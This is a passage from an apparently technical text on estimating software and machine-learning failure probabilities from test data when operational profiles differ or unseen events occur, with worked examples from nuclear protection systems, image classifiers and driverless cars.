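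The claim also depends on the simulated demands being representative of real ones. The argument that they are relies on features that Littlewood and Strigini describe for physical plant in general. A simulator can follow known physical laws, so when a pump stops, for example, the simulated temperatures and pressures change together as they would in the plant. A list of separate probabilities would get these combinations wrong. For events that the laws don't determine, the testers need realistic frequencies, which people who know the plant can help to estimate. The software also doesn't have thousands of customers who each use it differently.

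Littlewood and Strigini warn that no simulator reproduces a plant exactly and that the differences may bias the tests in one direction. The simulator may also leave out something that affects the software, and human operators are especially hard to imitate. A working reactor makes few real demands on its protection system, so the engineers have little experience to check their chosen frequencies against.

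An event can be missing from the tests even when the profile is correct. A kind of demand that arises once in 10,000 demands has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5,000 tests. The 99% bound already accounts for this chance, but only if the simulator produces that kind of demand at the right rate. Running more tests on the same simulator wouldn't correct a wrong rate.

Testers can leave less to chance when covering rare conditions. Littlewood and Strigini imagine control software that behaves quite differently when the temperature is within a narrow range, which happens 1% of the time. A hundred random tests have a 37% chance of missing that range. Testers can instead require exactly one test in every hundred to fall within it, or test it more heavily and correct for that in the calculation. Either way, they have to know that the range matters and that it occurs 1% of the time.

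### Profiles for image classifiers

A telephone service has a short list of operations, but an image classifier has, in a sense, only one, which is to name what is in the picture, so its use varies only in the pictures it receives. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore define the operational profile as a probability density over inputs. The density is higher around the kinds of image that users submit more often. The failure probability is the share of the density that falls on images the classifier gets wrong.

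Nobody can write down such a density from experience, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it from a dataset. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth hill of probability on each example and adds the hills. They then divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate, for each cell, the probability that the next input falls in it and the chance that the classifier gets such an input wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding the products gives the overall failure probability, as with Fone Follower's operations.

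Their first example is a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes. The square is divided into 250 × 250 cells, and the average error rate per cell is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the profile raises the average to 0.49%, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common. Testing all parts of the square equally would therefore have underestimated the failure rate.

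Real images have too many dimensions to divide into cells directly. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixel values, and one from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, has 3,072. Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks to compress these to 8 and 16 numbers respectively, then divided the compressed space into cells. Even ten divisions along each dimension would make 100 million cells for the digits and 10 million billion for the photographs. They tested the 170,000 most probable cells for the digits and the 23,000 most probable for the photographs.

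The weighting lowered the average error rate per cell from 10.7% to 3.7% for the digits, but only from 23.8% to 23.4% for the photographs. Both weighted rates are higher than the ordinary test errors, which were 2.4% for the digits and 8.5% for the photographs, partly because the method also tries slightly altered images, which can fool these classifiers.

The density is much harder to check than Musa's table. An engineer at AT&T could ask the sales department whether 15% of calls would be faxes, but there is nobody to ask whether the density in one corner of a compressed 16-dimensional space is right. Two images that differ in a way that matters to the classifier may also fall in the same cell. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and if a cell has no labelled examples, it treats the classifier's most common prediction there as correct. If the classifier is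 usually wrong in such a cell, the method counts the classifier's mistakes as successes.

The largest assumption is that the dataset is a random sample of real use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since developers often collect similar numbers of examples from every category so that the classifier learns them all. A road sign classifier, for example, might be trained on as many deer warning signs as stop signs. The estimated density would then reflect how the developers collected their examples, and it would fall quickly with distance from those examples.

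They suggest estimating the density from a separate set of images gathered in use or from similar applications. These images don't need labels, because the density depends only on which images arrive, so collecting enough of them takes far less work than building another test set. They also propose testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the probability and cautiously assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. Under that assumption, the untested 1% alone adds a failure probability of 1 in 100, ten times the limit claimed for the protection system at Sizewell B.

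## How changed frequencies alter a failure bound

If testers cover every kind of demand but in the wrong proportions, they have some evidence about everything users will do, which is better than missing a kind of demand altogether. Their failure bound can still become much weaker in use, and how much weaker depends mainly on the kind of demand with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

### A bound for a different mix of demands

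In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) extended the zero-failure bound to this situation. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, where each class of demand is a kind of plant incident and engineers may be unsure how often each kind will occur.

Let Qᵢ be the probability that a demand in deployment belongs to class i (Bishop and Povyakalo write this as pᵢ). Let nᵢ be the number of tests of that class, and fᵢ the unknown chance that the system fails on a demand from it. The failure probability in deployment is then

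q = Q₁f₁ + Q₂f₂ + Q₃f₃ + …

and the chance that the system passes every test is

(1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × (1 − f₃)^n₃ × …

As in the simple case, the testers rule out any set of failure rates that would have given the system less than a probability α of passing. The bound is the largest q among the sets that remain. Finding it exactly can be awkward, but (1 − f)^n is never more than e^(−nf), so every remaining set satisfies

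n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

This simpler condition can only raise the bound, so any error it introduces is cautious. Each term nᵢfᵢ is the expected number of failures in the tests of class i, so the condition limits the expected total for the whole campaign to 3.0 at 95% confidence, or 4.6 at 99%.

The worst case is whichever way of dividing this allowance among the classes makes q largest. Assigning one expected failure to class i raises fᵢ by 1/nᵢ, which raises q by Qᵢ/nᵢ. So the worst case puts the whole allowance into the class with the largest Qᵢ/nᵢ, and the bound is

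q ≤ max(Qᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

The other classes drop out of the formula because their tests give no information about the worst-covered class. Ten clean tests of a class are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about a quarter in that class, and a million more tests of other classes wouldn't change that. The bound means only that the testers can't rule out the system having its faults in the worst-covered class; it doesn't imply that the faults are there.

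A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the whole allowance can go to the worst-covered class only if that class has at least three tests at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. With fewer tests, the formula still gives a safe bound, but it is higher than necessary. A closer calculation sets that class's failure rate to 1 and assigns the rest of the allowance to the next worst-covered class.

When the test profile matches deployment, nᵢ = N × Qᵢ for every class, so every ratio Qᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N and the formula reduces to the usual ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise the bound grows by a factor S, the largest ratio of any class's share of use to its share of the tests. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so if they differ, some class has a ratio above 1. Any mismatch therefore weakens the bound, even one that makes failures rarer in practice.

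### Five classes and 3,000 tests

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the formula with a system that has passed 3,000 tests in five classes. Only six of those tests were in class 3. The table shows the effect of moving 10 percentage points of use from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share of use | Frequency ratio | Tests that fit the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 | 4.6 |
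| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 | 6 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 | 23.5 |

Before the change, the 95% bound is 3.0/3,000, or about 0.001. After it, class 3 has the largest ratio of use to tests, and the formula gives

(0.102/6) × 3.0 = 0.051.

With only six tests in the class, the approximation e^(−nf) is rather crude, and the exact bound is 0.040. A system that fails on 39.3% of class 3 demands and on nothing else has a 5% chance of passing all six tests, since 0.607⁶ = 0.05. Under the new mix it fails on 0.102 × 0.393, or 4.0%, of all demands. Under the old mix the same software would have failed on only 0.08%, about one-fiftieth as often, so the original claim of 0.001 was true of it.

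The last column of the table shows the loss another way. To assemble a set of tests in the new proportions, the testers can use all six tests of class 3, but only as many from the other classes as those proportions allow. That leaves 3,000/51, or about 59 tests. Miller and colleagues had suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation formally justifies this. The other 2,941 tests were correct and their results still hold, but they don't lower the bound for this mix of demands.

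### Extra tests as insurance

Testers who suspect that their profile is wrong can run extra tests before release. If a class's share of use might grow by up to Δ, running N × Δ extra tests of that class keeps its ratio of use to tests at or below 1/N. In the example, 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 extra tests of class 3 bring its total to 306. If the class then grows to 10.2% of use, its ratio is 0.102/306 = 1/3,000, and the bound stays at 0.001.

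However, the testers may have added tests to the wrong class. If class 1 gains the 10 percentage points instead, its ratio becomes 0.178/234 and the bound rises to 0.0023. To be safe whichever class grows, they need 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, a total of 1,500, which is half the size of the original campaign. The table below compares these options with running 1,500 extra tests in the original proportions.

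| Extra tests | Bound if use is as expected | Bound if 10 points move to class 3 | Bound if 10 points move to the worst possible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 300 in class 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 300 in every class | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,500 in the original proportions | 0.0007 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

More testing on the expected profile gives the best result if that profile is right, but it adds only three tests to class 3, so it gives almost no protection if the profile is wrong. The first 300 tests give the most benefit per test. They also still help if the change is larger than the testers planned for. If class 3 gained 20 points rather than 10, the bound would only double, to 0.002.

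Systems with many rare classes don't need 300 tests for each. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests per class. They calculate that giving 50 very rare classes at least five tests each would add no more than 250 tests to the roughly 4,600 needed to support a failure bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. But that bound holds only while each class with five tests makes up no more than 5/4,600 of use, or about 1 in 920. If one of them grew to 1% of use, the bound would rise to about 6 in 1,000.

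They also warn that the bound could rise by two orders of magnitude, for example if a class with an estimated probability of 1 in a million actually had a probability as high as 1 in 10,000. As with other errors in the profile, the effect depends on how low the claimed failure rate is. This error would raise a bound of 0.001 only to 0.0011. But after five million tests, five of them in this class, the 99% bound would be about 1 in a million, and the same error would raise it to about 60 in a million.

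Testers who know little about future use need many more tests. If they know only that no class will exceed a share p of use, every class needs (p/target) × ln(1/α) tests. With five classes and a maximum share of one half, a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 tests per class, or 7,500 in total, compared with 3,000 when the profile is known. With 50 classes and the same maximum share, the total rises to about 75,000.

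An earlier proposal avoids some of this problem by looking at the program rather than its users. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) treats the segments of a program's code as the classes and assumes that a fault is equally likely to be in any line. In one example, a program has a shared opening segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users divide evenly between the two, the bound rises by a factor of 17.2, which is the average across the three segments of the ratio of frequency in use to frequency in testing. If testers divide their runs evenly and users favour one branch 99 to 1, the average ratio is 1 and the bound doesn't change. Bishop called this fair testing, in which each branch gets runs in proportion to the amount of code that depends on it.

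The result is more optimistic than the later one because it averages over possible fault locations. If the fault is in the favoured branch, users run the faulty code nearly twice as often as the testers did, and a worst-case bound has to allow for that. Bishop also acknowledged that loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions would usually prevent testers from reaching a perfectly fair profile.

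### Changes within a class

All these calculations assume that each class has the same failure rate in testing and in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make this point about driverless cars, which developers often test on chosen traffic scenarios, in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They argue that such tests can support a reliability estimate if the analyst accounts for both how often each class of scenario occurs and how often the cases within it occur.

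Suppose all 75 test faxes for Musa's call-forwarding service were one page long, while customers mostly send 50-page contracts. Correcting the overall share of faxes would not account for a fault that affects long documents. The testers could divide faxes into short and long, but each new class would have fewer tests, and its share of use would be harder to estimate.

Classes work best when the system nearly always works or nearly always fails within each one, because the exact mix of inputs inside a class then matters little. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, looked for such classes to estimate a neural network's accuracy in a particular setting, such as a hospital, where checking each answer might require a biopsy. One approach groups inputs by how confident the network is, measures the accuracy in each group and weights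 it by the group's share of use. This worked very well when the network suited the new setting but badly when it didn't, since the confidence of a poorly performing network may also be unreliable. Choosing inputs to match the distribution of activity in the network's last hidden layer was more robust, and needed about half as many checked answers as random sampling for the same precision.

An assessor may also be able to compare two settings overall without knowing the frequency of every class. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has driven in a city through the winter and will next drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. For each season, the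 assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000.

Many priors fit those beliefs, so for each amount of evidence the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Here the claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this lowest confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

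Reweighting would give the same winter driving much more weight. If scenarios came in two classes, difficult and ordinary, the largest frequency ratio would be 0.91/0.86, or 1.06, and 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones. The two methods define confidence differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 945 also assumes that a difficult summer scenario is no harder for the car than a difficult winter one, which may not hold, since low sun on a dry road is a different problem from sleet. The Bayesian method doesn't need that assumption, but someone has to justify the 90%.

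### Weighting the types seen once

A similar correction works for the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate comes from taking each test out of the record in turn and checking whether its type appears anywhere else. To estimate the missing mass in deployment, the tester gives each of these checks a weight equal to the frequency ratio of the type, Q/P. The estimate becomes

(sum of the frequency ratios of the types seen exactly once) / N.

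If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let P(x) be the probability of type x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment, and consider any one of the N tests. It belongs to type x with probability P(x). The other N − 1 tests all belong to different types with probability (1 − P(x))^(N−1). When both happen, the test contributes Q(x)/P(x) to the sum. Its average contribution, added up over all types, is therefore

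Σ P(x) × (1 − P(x))^(N−1) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) × (1 − P(x))^(N−1).

Each term on the right is a type's probability in deployment multiplied by the chance that N − 1 tests miss it, so the sum is the average missing mass in deployment after N − 1 tests. The estimate is the mean of the tests' contributions, which all have the same average, so it is unbiased for a campaign of N − 1 tests. For the full campaign, it has the same slight upward bias as the ordinary estimate.

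P(x) cancels only if it isn't zero, so the estimate covers every type that had any chance of appearing in the tests, and no others.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved a more general result in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. Their method estimates a machine-learning model's error on future inputs whose distribution differs from that of its training data. It leaves out each example in turn, trains the model on the rest, measures the error on the example left out and weights that error by the frequency ratio. The average of these weighted errors is an unbiased estimate for a model trained on one example fewer, for any model and any measure of error. The weighted Good–Turing estimate is the special case in which "training" means listing the types in the remaining tests, and an error means that the type left out is not on the list.

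In one of their simulations, the analyst used the predicted errors to choose a setting for the model. The chosen models had an average error of 0.077 with the weights and 0.356 without them. The best possible choices had an average error of 0.069.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a simpler version of the weighting. It estimates the missing mass of "interesting" items by counting only the interesting ones seen once, which amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. An engineer could likewise exclude a fuzzer's rare paths from the count if only a deliberately mangled file could reach them.

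In the campaign of 100,000 runs with ten types seen once, suppose that nine of those types are as common in use as in testing and the tenth is 50 times as common. The estimate rises from 10⁻⁴ to

(9 × 1 + 50)/100,000 = 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

The tenth type is counted, even though the testers have now seen it, because it represents similar types that happened not to turn up. If one type that is rare in tests and common in use appeared exactly once, there are probably others that didn't appear.

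### What reweighting costs

That one type accounts for 50/59, or 85%, of the new estimate. If chance had kept it out of the tests, the estimate would have been 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. The usual measure of this kind of fragility is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. Nine weights of 1 and one of 50 give 59²/2,509, or about 1.4. The relative standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so it rises from about 32% for the unweighted estimate to about 85% for the weighted one.

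The effective sample size depends on which weights go into the formula. If the other 99,990 runs all have weights of about 1, the whole campaign has an effective sample size of about 97,700, which looks excellent, but the missing-mass estimate uses only the ten types seen once. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula for ignoring which quantity the analyst is estimating. The formula is meant to approximate the number of direct draws from the deployment distribution that would give an equally precise estimate, but that number varies with the quantity, because the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly.

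The five-class example shows how misleading this can be for a failure bound. After the change in use, its 3,000 tests have an effective sample size of 498, but only 59 tests fit the new mix. Rejection sampling, which keeps each test with a probability proportional to its frequency ratio, would also keep 59 tests on average. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing samples from gravitational-wave data, warns that the share of samples kept by rejection sampling and the effective sample size are different statistical concepts.

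Dividing ln(1/α) by 498, which is equivalent to using a formula Ehrenberger published in 2013, gives a bound of 0.006. Bishop and Povyakalo show that such a bound isn't safe. The system that fails on 39.3% of class 3 demands has a 5% chance of passing the tests and a failure probability of 0.040, nearly seven times the bound. The effective sample size reflects an average over the classes, but the faults may all be in one of them.

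Unequal weights aren't always harmful. To see more of a rare event, statisticians often sample from a distribution other than the one they care about and then correct with weights. This is called importance sampling. In his lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which should take about 18 days, takes more than 70. In his first attempt, he simulated 10,000 projects with every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9, and a single simulated project had 43% of the total weight.

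Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and ran 200,000 simulations. The estimated chance was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1%. The effective sample size was only 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with direct sampling. This approach relied on knowing which event he wanted to see and which tasks could cause it, knowledge that testers looking for unknown failures don't have.

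Owen also describes the defensive mixture, a way to limit the weights in advance. If testers draw at least a tenth of their tests from the deployment distribution and the rest from any other distribution, no type can have a frequency ratio above 10. The failure bound is then at most ten times what the same number of matched tests would give. As with the extra tests of class 3, testers have to take this precaution before they know whether they need it. In practice, they draw that tenth from their operational profile, so the limit is only as reliable as the profile.

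The frequency ratios are the hardest requirement to meet, because the estimate uses them only for types seen once, about which the testers know least. If the ratio of the tenth type in the running example could be anything from 5 to 500, the estimate could be anything from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁻³. Even if the testers knew exactly how often this type occurs in use, its ratio would still be uncertain, because a single appearance in 100,000 tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test probability anywhere from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Testers who use a generator with known probabilities can calculate P directly, but they still need Q.

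Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, studies a related problem in which the analyst learns each item's relative probability on seeing it. This is common in statistical physics, where a known formula gives the relative probability of every state. Braams remarks that statisticians may regard it as "cheating", because the analyst doesn't know these probabilities in an ordinary problem. Software testers usually don't know them either.

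Exact ratios wouldn't remove the largest risk either. In the earlier example, a path through the JPEG decoder is a million times as common in users' files as in fuzzer inputs. In most campaigns the fuzzer misses this path, so the path adds 1 in 1,000 to the true missing mass but nothing to the estimate. In 11% of campaigns the fuzzer reaches it exactly once, which adds 8 in 1,000 to the estimate even though the path is no longer missing. The errors cancel on average, as the proof shows, but an engineer runs only one campaign and will most likely see no sign of the path.

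With a random sample of real demands, the engineer would not need ratios and could count the demands of types that the tests never reached. Among 3,000 files from users, about three would use the decoder's untested path.

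## Events that testing could not have produced

The fuzzer in that example had about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the decoder's untested path with each input. Other demands have no chance of appearing in a test campaign. A driving simulator without snow won't produce a snowy road, however long it runs. A demand like this, with zero probability in testing and a positive probability in deployment, is a novel event. Its frequency ratio would have a zero in the denominator, so reweighting the test results can't account for it.

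*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) defines the missing-mass problem in terms of further draws from the same distribution, so the problem excludes events that testing could not have produced.

### Why test data can't show how common novel events are

Suppose the testers have got almost everything right. With probability 1 − ε, a demand in deployment comes from the test profile P, in exactly the right proportions. With probability ε, it is a novel event. In symbols,

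Q = (1 − ε) × P + ε × R,

where R is the distribution of the novel events. Any deployment distribution splits into a part that testing could produce and a part that it couldn't. This one is generous to the testers, because the first part matches their profile perfectly.

All the test data come from P, so the probability of a record of 100,000 runs is the product of the probabilities of its runs under P. That product doesn't include ε, so the record is equally likely whether ε is 0, 1% or 50%. The same is true of any number the testers calculate from the record.

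No estimator of ε can avoid this problem. If a method produces an estimate below 0.1% in 95 out of 100 campaigns when there are no novel events, it also does so in 95 out of 100 when novel events make up 1% of use. A cautious upper limit has the same problem. To hold at least 95% of the time whatever ε is, the limit must equal 100% at least 95% of the time when ε is 100%. It then equals 100% just as often when ε is 0.

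In the campaign of 100,000 runs with ten types seen once, the estimated missing mass was 10⁻⁴. If ε is 1%, the probability that the next demand in use belongs to a type the tests missed is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101,

or 1.01%, about a hundred times the estimate. Further testing makes the ratio worse. After ten million runs with ten types seen once, the estimate would be one in a million and the true figure 1.0001%, about 10,000 times as high.

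Novel events undermine the zero-failure bound just as much. The campaign's 99% bound was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but if the system fails on half of all novel events, it fails on at least 0.5% of demands in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the equivalent result for machine learning. Two problems can match on all the training data and differ outside it, so a learner trained only on that data can't guarantee a low error on both.

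The argument also applies to Bayesian methods. An analyst who starts out thinking that ε is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2% will think the same after a billion tests, unless they already believed that ε is connected to something the tests reveal.

Some results of this kind hold even without novel events. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem about learners that must choose from a fixed set of rules. In the theorem's example, no event is more than twice as common in the new setting as in the old one, yet no amount of labelled data from the old setting can replace a sample from the new one. Such a sample can be small. If novel events make up 1% of real demands (ε = 1%), a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

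### Limits that depend on how far apart P and Q are

Testers can put an upper bound on the unseen mass in deployment if they can say how much P and Q differ. Let U be the set of types that the tests missed. Then P(U) is the missing mass in testing, assumed here to be exactly 10⁻⁴, and Q(U) is the probability of those types in deployment.

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance. It is the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any set of demands, and it equals half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all types. Since the gap for U can't be larger than the largest gap,

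Q(U) ≤ P(U) + total variation distance.

In the mixture, the set of novel events has the largest gap, with probability ε in use and 0 in testing, so the distance is ε. When ε = 1%, the limit is 1.01%, almost exactly the true value.

The weakness of this limit is that it can never be lower than the distance itself. In the driverless car example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Even if the seasons differed in no other way, the distance would be 0.05, so the limit on unseen scenarios in summer would be just over 5%. The limit is this high even though summer driving is easier, because the formula includes the case where the whole difference could consist of scenarios the car has never encountered.

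A second measure, the chi-square divergence, uses the frequency ratios:

1 + χ² = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x))².

This is the average squared frequency ratio over the tests. If P and Q are the same, χ² is 0. The limit follows in two steps. The probability of U in deployment is the sum, over the types in U, of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two sets of factors, then gives

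Q(U) ≤ √P(U) × √(1 + χ²) = √(P(U) × (1 + χ²)).

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) give this short proof in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*. With P(U) = 10⁻⁴ and χ² = 3, the limit on the unseen mass in use is √(0.0001 × 4) = 0.02, or 2%. A divergence of 3 corresponds to an effective sample size of about a quarter of the tests, but it allows the unseen mass to be up to 200 times as large in use as in testing.

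An inequality in *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) also accounts for the types outside U, which lowers the limit slightly, to 1.7%. No formula that uses only these two numbers can give a lower limit, because this limit can be reached. If every unseen type were 174 times as common in use as in testing, and everything else about 2% rarer, χ² would be 3 and the unseen mass would be 1.74%.

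The table compares the two limits for four ways use could differ from testing. The missing mass in testing is 0.01% in each case.

| How use differs from testing | Total variation limit | Chi-square limit (simple form) | Actual unseen mass in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of demands are novel events | 1.01% | none | 1.01% |
| Every unseen type is 174 times as common | 1.74% | 2.0% | 1.74% |
| One tested type grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands and another shrinks from 50% to 40% | 10.01% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
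| One unseen type goes from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 | 1.01% | above 100% | 1.01% |

The total variation limit is useless when the distance is larger than the figure the testers hope to claim. The chi-square limit is useless when P(U) × (1 + χ²) reaches 1. Any novel event, even one that arises once in a trillion demands, makes χ² infinite and the limit useless. An event that is almost impossible in testing can also make the limit useless, as the last row shows.

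Because the chi-square limit depends on the square root of the missing mass, the missing mass has to fall by a larger factor than the limit. To bring the limit down to 0.1% with χ² = 3, the testers would need a missing mass of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, 400 times lower than the one they have.

A better-known measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does worse with rare events. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) quotes a limit that becomes, in the notation used here,

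Q(U) ≤ (divergence + ln 2) / ln(1/P(U)).

If P and Q were identical, the divergence would be 0 and the true unseen mass would be 0.01%, but this formula would still give an upper limit of 7.5%. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) makes the general point that Kullback–Leibler limits suit ordinary probabilities. For rare events, it uses the Rényi family of divergences, one of which is equivalent to chi-square.

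The most useful limit requires the strongest assumption, that no type is more than M times as common in use as in testing. The unseen mass in use, Q(U), is then at most M times the unseen mass in testing, P(U). If a defensive mixture draws a tenth of its tests from real demands, M is at most 10, so an unseen mass of 0.01% in testing can be at most 0.1% in use. The assumption also rules out novel events, because anything that happens in use must have some chance of appearing in the tests.

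Calculating any of these limits requires information about Q, which the test record doesn't contain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of vehicle test scenarios with the conditions expected in real use, using categories such as weather and road type. Because those conditions are known only from limited data, the method gives an interval instead of a single figure.

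Merging types into categories can hide a difference between P and Q but can't create one. If test faxes all have one page and real ones all have more, faxes can make up 15% of calls in both distributions while the distributions are still at least 0.15 apart. A limit on unseen types requires the divergence between P and Q over individual types, including those nobody has seen.

### Rare, missed and impossible

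People often describe an event as "not covered by testing" without saying which of several situations they mean. Musa's call-forwarding service can illustrate three of them. First, suppose the test generator forwards calls only to numbers outside the service. No test can then include two subscribers forwarding their calls to each other, but two colleagues could easily do this in real use and send a call round in a loop.

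| Event | Probability in testing | In 500 tests | Effect of more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the database | 0.009 | four or five on average | a better estimate of its failure rate |
| Recovery from a hardware failure | 1 in a million | 99.95% chance of none | it will appear eventually |
| Two subscribers forward calls to each other | 0 | none | none |

The audit is rare, but the testers have seen it, so they have a little evidence about how often it fails. Further tests will add to that evidence.

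Hardware recovery could have occurred in testing but happened not to. The Good–Turing estimate is meant for such events, and more testing helps, though it can take a long time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one recovery requires about three million tests. For the decoder path that AFL reaches once in a billion inputs, the same chance requires three billion inputs, or about 24 days at the speed of Böhme's run.

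The forwarding loop is impossible under the test profile, so even five billion tests would provide no evidence about it unless someone changed the test generator. The same problem occurred in flight on the Ariane 5 rocket, when inertial guidance software inherited from Ariane 4 received speeds that the older rocket's trajectory could not have produced.

The test record looks the same whether an event is missing by chance or because the tests could not have produced it. An engineer can often find out which by reading the test generator's code and settings, and can learn more from an hour of this than from another week of tests. But this works only for events the engineer thinks to look for.

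Researchers in causal inference draw a similar distinction. To compare treated and untreated people, they need both in every group. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* separates groups in which one kind is missing by chance from groups in which it can't exist. People born without a uterus, for example, can't have a hysterectomy. Researchers can restrict a study to the groups that contain both, but the results then apply only to those groups. A manufacturer can likewise limit its reliability claim to the conditions it tested, as long as something keeps the product within them.

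*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes "benign" missing examples, which are absent from a training set by chance, from "malignant" ones, which are absent because the data came from the wrong distribution. More data fixes only the benign kind. The malignant kind includes both groups that are hard to reach and groups that cannot be reached at all, which are better treated separately.

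This remedy works for groups that are hard to reach. It assumes that the data come from several overlapping sources, so that many items appear more than once. It uses the pattern of duplicates to estimate how many items are missing, then gives more weight to examples similar to the missing ones or creates artificial ones. In experiments, this often improved the model. But if none of the sources can reach people without internet access, the pattern of duplicates is the same whether there are a thousand such people or a million.

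### What engineers know in advance

The mixture argument applies to someone whose only evidence is the test record, but engineers usually have other evidence. They know how pumps behave and what the weather is like in the next city, and they may know how earlier products fared with new customers. If they can justify an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old one, test data can support a claim about both.

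Lee and colleagues study a mathematical case in which a learner sees only positive examples, such as pictures of elephants, and must learn to tell elephants from everything else. Without assumptions, this is impossible for almost every interesting class of rules. The researchers add unlabelled examples from a second distribution and a known limit on how common any set of real cases can be, given its probability in that distribution. The chi-square limit is one version of this condition. With these additions, any class of rules that can be learned from ordinary labelled data can also be learned from positive examples.

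Engineers can seldom state their knowledge as a divergence or justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "we are 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 2,000". Conservative Bayesian inference, which produced the figures for winter and summer driving, needs only these statements. It uses the worst prior that fits them, so the result doesn't depend on details that nobody can justify.

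Bishop and colleagues worked out this example. Before any testing, the worst prior that fits the statement puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105.

One success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst remaining prior gives a failure probability of 0.00057. Without the expert's judgment, those 50 demands would support only an upper limit of about 9% on the failure rate, at 99% confidence. The tests have ruled out very bad systems, and nearly all the rest of the claim comes from the expert. However many tests the system passes, the figure never falls below 0.0005, because the expert never said that the failure rate might be lower.

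### Moving to a new city

This calculation still assumes that the tests are representative. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a driverless car that moves from City A to City B. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than the human average, about one in 92 million miles. It is already 90% confident that, in City A, the car is a hundred times safer than that average. With this belief, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim in City A, whereas a classical test would need 275 million.

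How many more miles the car needs in City B depends on how confident the company is that City B is no more dangerous for it than City A:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | more than 170 million |

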